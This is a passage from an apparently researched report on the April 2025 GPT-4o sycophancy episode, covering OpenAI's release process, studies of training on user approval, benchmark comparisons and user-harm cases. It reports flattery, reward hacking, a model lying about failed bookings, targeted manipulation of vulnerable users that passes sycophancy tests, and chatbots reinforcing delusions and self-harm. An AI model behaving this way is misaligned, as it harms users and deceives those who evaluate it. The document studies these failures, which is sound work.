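But the release policy probably made the mistake more likely. OpenAI reviewed routine updates less strictly than major ones, and it expected this update to be subtle. It publishes safety reports, called system cards, for "big new launches". It uses red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new features. A company that releases many updates it expects to be small can end up putting a large change through the lighter process.

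Easy reversal can also change how people argue about a launch. On the OpenAI Podcast, Chen and Turley compared releasing models today to releasing software, with frequent updates that the company can roll back if they don't work. One of them said there was no substitute for fast feedback, and that having to revert something was "fine". That attitude makes sense for many faults, but it puts a tester with a vague objection in a weak position, because the downside of waiting is obvious while a bad launch appears easy to undo.

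Lambert linked speed to the failure more directly, writing that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had expanded its evaluations. Each new reward signal can produce new kinds of behaviour, and someone has to work out how to test for them. If training changes every few weeks and new tests take months to reach the launch process, testing falls further behind. Slower releases would give testers time to catch up, but so would a rule against using a new reward signal until staff have a test for its likely side effects.

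There is some evidence of pressure on testing at the time. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025, two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. But that report was about safety testing in general, and neither insider account describes a tester asking for more time on the April version and being refused.

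### Negligence or honest error

Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because of the backlash. He thought they were attributing a simple error in training and evaluation to "malice". He had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and said they were not thinking at all about increasing user retention. They had more immediate problems, such as deciding which sensitive questions a model should answer. He also suggested that people inside the labs may overlook such faults because they use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, and so don't see what an average user sees.

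Lambert's defence is stronger for the people who trained the model than for those who decided to release it. He was writing nine days after the launch, and the Times later reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for Turley's product team. The researchers may not have been trying to increase engagement, even though their colleagues chose among the finished models partly by how often people came back.

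*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence. The allegations concern OpenAI's conduct over a much longer period than one week in April.

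The evidence fits carelessness about a known risk better than a plan to flatter people. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, had a written rule against it and could easily have tested for it. Some of its staff had warned about training too heavily on user preferences, and its own specialists were uneasy about the finished model. Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing as much as it did, but found the failure alarming enough to call for a review of all its release procedures. Proving a plan would require evidence that the people who approved the launch recognised the flattery and wanted it because it brought users back, and neither insider account reports any.

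## Experiments on training with user approval

OpenAI blames the April version's sycophancy on several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings, that together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and published no data to support it. Other researchers have tested parts of the explanation by measuring how people rate agreeable advice or by training models on user approval and observing how they changed.

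### How mixing rewards can favour flattery

A toy example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

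$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. At that point the main signal still has 62.5% of the weight, and the scores it gives the two replies have not changed.

Flattery can become more common well before then. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed training on human preferences mathematically. In the standard version of the problem, training raises a model's reward while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. With only two possible replies, the solution is

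$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{flattering})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{honest})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{flattering})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{honest})} \times e^{\beta (R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{honest}})}$$

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The table continues the toy example for a model that flattered people 10% of the time before training, with β set to 10.

| Weight on ratings | Honest reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Flattering replies after training |
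|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 5.7% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 23% |

With no weight on ratings, training almost eliminates flattery. With a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, but flattery is about ten times as common as under the main signal alone. Ratings can therefore increase flattery by weakening the main signal's influence, even without outweighing it. This is roughly what OpenAI described.

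Shapira and colleagues also showed that the effect depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with users' mistakes, training has little to amplify. Altman had implied that the March version was already somewhat sycophantic, so the April training probably had some sycophancy to amplify. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common, and models drifted in every set-up they tried. However, they defined sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief, while the behaviour people saw in April also included praise and emotional validation.

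### Whether people reward agreement

The mechanism matters only if people rate agreeable replies higher. Early evidence came from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also examined existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views.

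Ratings from ordinary users may be more biased than ratings from paid annotators. Lambert quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. ChatGPT users do both when they rate replies with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in whether it is brilliant, unlike an annotator.

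In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how sycophantic replies affect users. In the most realistic experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat, some with a model that endorsed their actions and others with one that did not.

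People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

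The live-chat result should be interpreted with some care, because people are sometimes right and owe no one an apology. The imagined disputes avoid this problem but are less realistic. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They do show that replies that distort someone's judgement can also earn a higher rating from that person.

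The participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Telling them that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

Sycophancy can also do damage without earning higher ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to find faults in two small prediction programs. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that tended to confirm their mistaken ideas, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers gave the chatbots different instructions rather than training them differently.

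| | Sycophantic chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Results varied widely between students, but the gap in performance was statistically significant. Even so, 71% of the students did not notice the sycophancy when asked to compare the two chatbots. Some blamed their own questions for the poorer answers. If these students had rated the chatbots with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they might well have rated both equally.

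On other questions, however, the students gave the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and were more likely to say that the program had improved. Users can therefore provide some useful evidence about sycophancy if asked about the result of the work as well as whether they liked the help.

### What happens when developers train on approval

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's new reward comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its score alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts and tested them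 on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model learned this association and began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

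At Meta, the model could learn to add a cheerful farewell much more easily than it could learn to give better advice. Lambert had suspected a similar problem at OpenAI. He wrote that when developers combine several rewards, reinforcement learning increases the simplest one, and he thought the reward based on users' thumbs ratings had probably been too easy to exploit.

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores because users rarely react warmly to them. These findings support OpenAI's account of how user ratings can weaken other signals.

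The parallel is incomplete. Meta did not measure sycophancy, and the changes it reported were a more cheerful tone and unnecessary farewells. Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, often in emotional conversations, and Meta's reward had no equivalent of a thumbs-down. The weights cannot be compared with the threshold in the toy example because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward. The gain from the 0.1 weight was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%.

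In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated rather than real users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and learned from their ratings, and the updated model was used in the next round.

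Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model learned to encourage users to take drugs or commit violence when they wanted that encouragement and rated it highly. In another test, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users who heard about the error gave it bad ratings.

In the most relevant test, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their characters and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Because the model had these descriptions, the test does not show how well it would identify vulnerable people from ordinary chats, but ChatGPT's memory can also give it information of this kind.

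When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard sycophancy tests. This weakens the idea that adding any sycophancy test would have protected OpenAI's users, although the April version flattered people far more openly than a model that targets 2% of users.

### Warmth as another cause

A model can become more sycophantic without being trained on any ratings. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts and meaning the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

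The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was larger when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief along with the question (11 points).

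Any fine-tuning can affect a model's performance, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. This makes warmth the likely cause, although the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways. The warm replies were shorter on average, but controlling for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7 points.

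Tone and sycophancy were linked in the warmth experiment, although OpenAI treated them as separate when it described its testers' warning. People often soften the truth when they want to be kind, and a model trained on human writing may learn the two habits together.

Standard tests would also have missed this change. Most of the warm models did as well as before on mathematics and broad knowledge, and refused harmful requests about as often. OpenAI had relied on similar evaluations for the April version.

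The experiment also suggests a possible explanation other than OpenAI's. If engineers had aimed for a warmer personality through other parts of training, they could have made the model more sycophantic even without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How well the evidence fits OpenAI's explanation

The experiments make the explanation plausible because they support each of its steps. People tend to prefer agreement, training on approval changes a model's manner and makes it somewhat less useful, and a modest shift in weights can be enough to cause this.

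None of these experiments used the April version, OpenAI's feedback data or its reward weights, so they cannot show how much of the flattery came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much came from the other changes in the update. They also cannot show how much weight the ratings had, or whether a smaller weight would have been safe.

OpenAI could settle much of this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. It could retrain the April version once without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and once with that reward but without the other changes, then score all the versions for sycophancy. If sycophancy disappeared only in the run without the thumbs reward, that reward would be the cause. If it fell a little in both runs, the cause would be the combination of changes. OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 does not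 report such a comparison.

### Why sycophancy is hard to train away

If ratings weaken the restraint on sycophancy, developers could restore it by penalising agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. Developers would still need a reliable way to recognise when a user is wrong, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault.

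Simple remedies for sycophancy can make a model worse at accepting valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced how often a Llama model gave in by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected its own mistakes after seeing real evidence by about 50 points. The model had become less able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct mistakes reduced this trade-off but did not remove it.

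Williams and colleagues had similar trouble. When they mixed ordinary safety training into their simulated rounds, the model scored better on safety tests but kept encouraging harmful behaviour. After they used another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking customers out of their trips.

These difficulties strengthen the case for keeping releases reversible, since a company can roll back an update before it has a better training method. But the rollback didn't solve the training problem, which OpenAI would face again in the next update that used people's ratings.

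### What an A/B test of approval can miss

OpenAI trained the April version partly on users' approval and then counted approval in its A/B test, so training and testing were prone to miss the same problems. Meta's results show how closely two such measurements can agree. For ten earlier versions of its chatbot, which Meta had not trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. The score therefore accounted for about 90% of the variation in the test results. Han and colleagues saw the score as a useful way to screen new models before release. The correlation also means that developers learn little from counting hearts in a live test that they could not have calculated beforehand.

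They warned against relying on the score alone because it mainly captures positive tone, and recommended separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. For example, the version with the largest weight on hearts won the A/B test with 28% more hearts, even though it was the least helpful of the three. It had also developed an odd habit of saying goodbye, which the researchers found by reading replies.

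Averages can hide targeted harm even more completely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a new model raises their approval rate from 50% to 90% by encouraging their worst ideas. If other users' approval stays the same, average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and the harm appears in the A/B test as a small improvement.

Sycophancy can raise both user approval and return visits, so measuring return visits does not fix the problem with approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were about 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. At Meta, new users who gave more thumbs-ups on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. The finding that users of the April version returned more often was therefore weak evidence that it served them better.

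A/B tests can still help if they measure something flattery cannot improve. Bo and colleagues checked whether the students' programs worked on new data. Developers can also ask questions with known answers and add a false belief or a sad remark to the prompt, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Personal advice is harder to score because it often has no correct answer, but people outside the conversation can at least judge it without having been flattered.

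The simulation by Williams and colleagues complicates the argument that companies make AI safer by learning from real use. Its rounds were a small version of iterative deployment. In each round, the model learned more about pleasing its users, and its behaviour got worse. More frequent releases would only have sped this up.

Real use revealed the model's sycophancy in April, but through public complaints rather than ratings. OpenAI had trained the model to please the person in the conversation, and this did not make its replies appealing to other people who saw them in screenshots.

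## Tests of ChatGPT versions before and after the rollback

The version that OpenAI restored at the end of April 2025 was also too flattering. Altman had hinted at this when he referred to "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. The rollback therefore reversed only the latest increase in flattery.

### Why OpenAI stopped at the March version

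OpenAI could have gone back further, to the January version or an earlier one, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Each release includes both a model's skills and its behavior, so restoring older behavior this way also means giving up newer skills.

In its first post, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior" than the April version, which leaves open whether it was balanced enough. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described GPT-4o's growing sycophancy in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* as a steady trend that the April update amplified. Even before the update, he found a stark difference between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's flagship model at the time.

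A simple formula shows what a test would need to establish. Let S be a version's score on some measure of sycophancy, and S<sub>ok</sub> the highest score OpenAI would accept. The share of the excess that the rollback removed is

$$\frac{S_{\text{April}} - S_{\text{March}}}{S_{\text{April}} - S_{\text{ok}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the April version scored 40 on a sycophancy test and the acceptable level was 10. Rolling back to the March version would have removed 93% of the excess if that version scored 12, but only a third if it scored 30. Users would have seen ChatGPT improve in both cases.

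After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea metaphorically but said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. A moderately sycophantic model could easily have given the same answer, so spot checks cannot show whether ChatGPT was still moderately sycophantic.

### No score for the April version

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the April version's sycophancy taken while it was in use. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, and outsiders had only a few days to test the model. OpenAI also changed the system prompt on Sunday night, so tests on Saturday and Monday would have used the same model with different instructions.

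*Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) is the closest attempt at such a comparison. It presents a benchmark that Thacker and a friend built in response to the April examples. It was published on 30 April, the day after the rollback ended, and doesn't specify a version of GPT-4o. The benchmark uses prompts with a doubtful or paranoid premise and checks whether the model questions it. One prompt mentions hearing that plants grow better when people talk to them, then asks whether tone matters. A model that answers without questioning the premise might be flattering the user, or it might have failed to detect that the premise is doubtful.

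The formula's result cannot be calculated without a score for the April version. OpenAI could still calculate it by running the March and April versions on the same questions, if it has kept both.

### GPT-4o compared with GPT-5

Most measurements of GPT-4o from later in 2025 compare it with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default model that August. OpenAI tested both on a fixed set of prompts for its GPT-5 system card. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 5.2 (64% lower), and the version that reasons before answering scored 4 (72% lower). However, OpenAI was testing its own products, and the listing identifies the older model only as a GPT-4o "baseline".

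Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models in 2025, when the two companies evaluated each other's systems, and found some sycophancy in models from both.

The most detailed independent comparison is *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026). In early October 2025, they ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who is easily drawn into strange ideas. The 14 opening messages involved subjects such as conspiracy theories, signs of mania and pseudoscience. Research assistants ran half of the conversations by pasting messages into ChatGPT by hand. The other half went through the API, which developers use to connect their software to a model.

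Two research assistants graded every reply. They marked each instance of a behaviour as mild (1), moderate (2) or strong (3), and could mark several in one reply. The score for a behaviour is the average total per turn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14 \times 20}\sum_{c=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{20} s_{c,t}$$

where s<sub>c,t</sub> is the total strength of that behaviour in turn t of conversation c.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
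|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or overt praise | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT itself, GPT-5 scored 53% lower than GPT-4o on sycophancy. Based on the standard errors, the difference is between roughly 0.3 and 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reinforcement of delusions fell further, by 70%. The small rise in pushback could easily be due to chance.

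The two human graders often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy. Their scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.21, though averaging over 280 replies removes some of that noise. Kirgis and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the conversations, and their main results held whichever grader they used. The simulated user was unusually suggestible, so the scores measure how the models handle a difficult kind of conversation, not how often they flatter ordinary users.

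A test of one or two messages would have missed most of the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The two models reinforced delusions and escalated about equally in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations. GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

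These results suggest that the rollback left much of the sycophancy in place. Months later, GPT-4o was still about twice as sycophantic as its successor in one test and nearly three times as sycophantic in another. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. But it is hard to be sure which version of GPT-4o this evidence concerns.

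### Which version a score describes

Accounts disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the November 2024 version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified it as the March 2025 version, and their account is more reliable because they interviewed OpenAI employees. OpenAI told users only that they had "an earlier version".

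By the end of April 2025 there had been at least seven versions of GPT-4o: the original, the five updates up to March, and the April version. Developers could use some of them under fixed, dated names. Tests of those versions are repeatable, but they may never have been the versions most people talked to. The version available as "chatgpt-4o-latest" was closer to the one in ChatGPT, but it changed with each update, so someone who repeated a test a month later might have been testing a different model.

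GPT-4o can behave differently in ChatGPT and through the API, even at the same time. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, and reinforced delusions about half as much. OpenAI's documentation presents the underlying models as the same, but ChatGPT may add its own system prompt and safety filters, or pass a sensitive conversation to another model. The difference in sycophancy was small enough to be due to chance, so API tests may be a better guide to ChatGPT's sycophancy than to how it responds to someone in distress.

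A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results with a mid-August 2025 test of the same 14 prompts. In August, GPT-5's chat model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the proportions had roughly reversed, according to the same automated grader, while GPT-4o had hardly changed. The human graders found a smaller ratio of good to bad behaviour in October, about 2.6 to 1. OpenAI says an October update helped ChatGPT recognise distress and calm conversations down, which might explain the reversal.

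The August test came from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by the researcher Sam Paech. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, with higher scores being safer. That seems to conflict with the poor August result for GPT-5's chat model, but the two results may describe different models, because OpenAI also offers developers a GPT-5 that is separate from the one in ChatGPT.

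The October audit therefore did not directly measure the March version of GPT-4o. It tested whatever version ChatGPT offered under that name five months after the rollback.

### Tests that measure different things

Tests define sycophancy differently, so knowing the exact version would not settle how sycophantic it was. *SycEval* challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often they changed them. ChatGPT-4o changed its answer in 56.71% of cases, the lowest rate of the three assistants tested, and Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest rate, at 62.47%. ELEPHANT, the benchmark for excessive validation, produced almost the opposite ranking. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o had some of the highest rates of social sycophancy and Gemini-1.5-Flash had the lowest.

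The two tests used different Gemini models, so the rankings are not strictly comparable. Still, a model can stick to its arithmetic answers fairly well when challenged and also be quick to tell people they behaved admirably. The praise is closer to what people complained about in April.

Syco-bench shows the same problem within a single benchmark. Its four tests measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, rates an idea more highly when the user claims it, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differed considerably on each test, but a high score on one only weakly predicted high scores on the others, so a company could improve its score on one test without reducing most of the flattery. Syco-bench also runs the tests with and without the system prompt from each company's website, which helps when comparing an API model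 with a chatbot.

### Overcorrection

Training against sycophancy can make a model resist valid corrections, and some tests reward this. *SycEval* reports that the three assistants it tested changed to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. Its headline sycophancy rate, 58.19%, combines the two. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score of zero, but on these figures it would miss about three good corrections for every bad change it avoided.

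Ma and colleagues, who trained small open models to resist pressure, measured the two behaviours separately:

$$\text{yielding} = \frac{\text{right answers abandoned after a bare objection}}{\text{questions answered correctly at first}}$$

$$\text{updating} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{questions answered wrongly at first}}$$

A good model rarely yields to bare insistence and often updates on evidence. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time and updated 60.7% of the time, so insistence moved it more easily than evidence did. Qwen3-8B yielded only 17.1% of the time and updated 53.7% of the time. All four models were too ready to believe users' unsupported objections. They also gave too little weight to evidence from users, updating less often when it came as the user's own claim than when the same evidence came as a reference note.

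Training models to resist pressure reduced yielding on all four sets of questions for three of the models, but at least one of the two measures of updating got worse in nine of those twelve combinations of model and question set. Qwen, which yielded little to begin with, yielded more on every set after the training. Training a model to accept evidence could also increase yielding. On one set of mathematical questions, it raised Llama-3.1's updating by 15 points and its yielding by 11.7 points.

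The researchers also found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one alone. These models are far smaller than ChatGPT's, and the experiment concerned factual answers more than praise, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The caution about scoring still applies to ChatGPT. *SycoBench-600* addresses it by testing whether an assistant accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones. A falling sycophancy score is much better evidence of improvement when the developer also reports how often the assistant accepts correct suggestions.

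### ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI's recent safety reports prominently cover problems related to flattery, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's everyday defaults on 6 August. OpenAI ran long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and scored every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as the model it replaced, except on self-harm, where it was significantly worse. OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments. OpenAI had also given live results more weight than an internal warning in April 2025, but it relied then on users' approval rather than a count of undesirable replies.

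The same report shows that one model name can still refer to two different models. On release day, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new model in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The report does distinguish them, as the August and July versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) opens with seven main points about the model's safety, none of which is about sycophancy. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. None of these results can be compared with GPT-4o's 14.5, because they measure different behaviour. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, since its tests and graders change.

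Outside research gives reason to doubt that sycophancy has gone away across the industry. Губайловский reports in a Russian news article, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. In November 2026, TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* described work at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood, then repeated it after enough pushing. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since that study.

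## Reports of harm to users and which version they point to

Most of the serious harm that people blame on GPT-4o's flattery either began before the April version existed or continued long after OpenAI withdrew it. The April version may well have hurt people too, but no public record separates that harm from harm that occurred under other versions.

### Cases found by journalists

Hill and Valentino-DeVries compiled the largest collection of reports, finding nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT assured a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had come up with a formula that could break the internet, and urged him to alert national security agencies.

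Georgetown Law summarised earlier New York Times reporting on similar cases. One man came to suspect he was living in a false reality, and ChatGPT told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became romantically attached to the chatbot. His behaviour became erratic, and he died after charging at police officers with a knife. OpenAI told the Times it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior", and the word "existing" implies that the trouble started with the user.

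Some of these people may have talked to ChatGPT for hours because they were already becoming manic. The reporters were also looking for crises, so they had no comparable group of people who used ChatGPT and stayed well. Nearly 50 cases among hundreds of millions of users are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem was. They are better evidence of how it developed, because ChatGPT's replies endorsed delusions that a careful listener would have questioned.

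Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the effects lasted only a few hours for some people and weeks or months for others. The April version was in use for about five days, so anyone in a crisis lasting several weeks must have spent most of it talking to another version.

### Adam Raine

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and tendency towards sycophancy, and say his exchanges with it began in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

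His death came before the April update, though the two are easy to confuse because they happened in the same month. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* places his final conversation in the early morning of 11 April 2025, and *News Alert* (2025), a summary of that complaint, dates his death to the same day. OpenAI began releasing the update 13 days later, so it cannot have contributed to his death.

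Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that he began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If the lawsuit is right, these conversations began before the March version too.

The parents' original complaint blamed his death on deliberate design choices rather than a bad update, calling it "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case." The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm to increase engagement. According to Futurism, those changes to the Model Spec were made in May 2024 and February 2025. If the allegation is true, rolling back one version of the model would not have removed the cause.

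In response to the original lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he was thinking.

### The dated cases and the versions in use

The table lists each event with a known date alongside the version of GPT-4o that was ChatGPT's default at the time. Individual users could have chosen another model.

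| Event | Date | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's exchanges with ChatGPT begin | September 2024 | September 2024 version |
| ChatGPT discusses suicide methods with him, according to the lawsuit | By January 2025 | An earlier version than March |
| Altman and other leaders receive a wave of strange emails | March 2025 | January version until 27 March, then the March version |
| Adam Raine dies | 11 April 2025 | March version |
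| Mass shooting at Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | March version |
| OpenAI releases and withdraws the April version | 24 to 29 April 2025 | April version |
| A man named Soelberg kills his mother, then himself | August 2025 | March version until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August |

The emails are the earliest sign of the behaviour that reached OpenAI's leadership. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that they put it "on our radar". The March version was in use for only the last five days of March, so many of the people who sent the emails had probably been talking to the January version or an older one.

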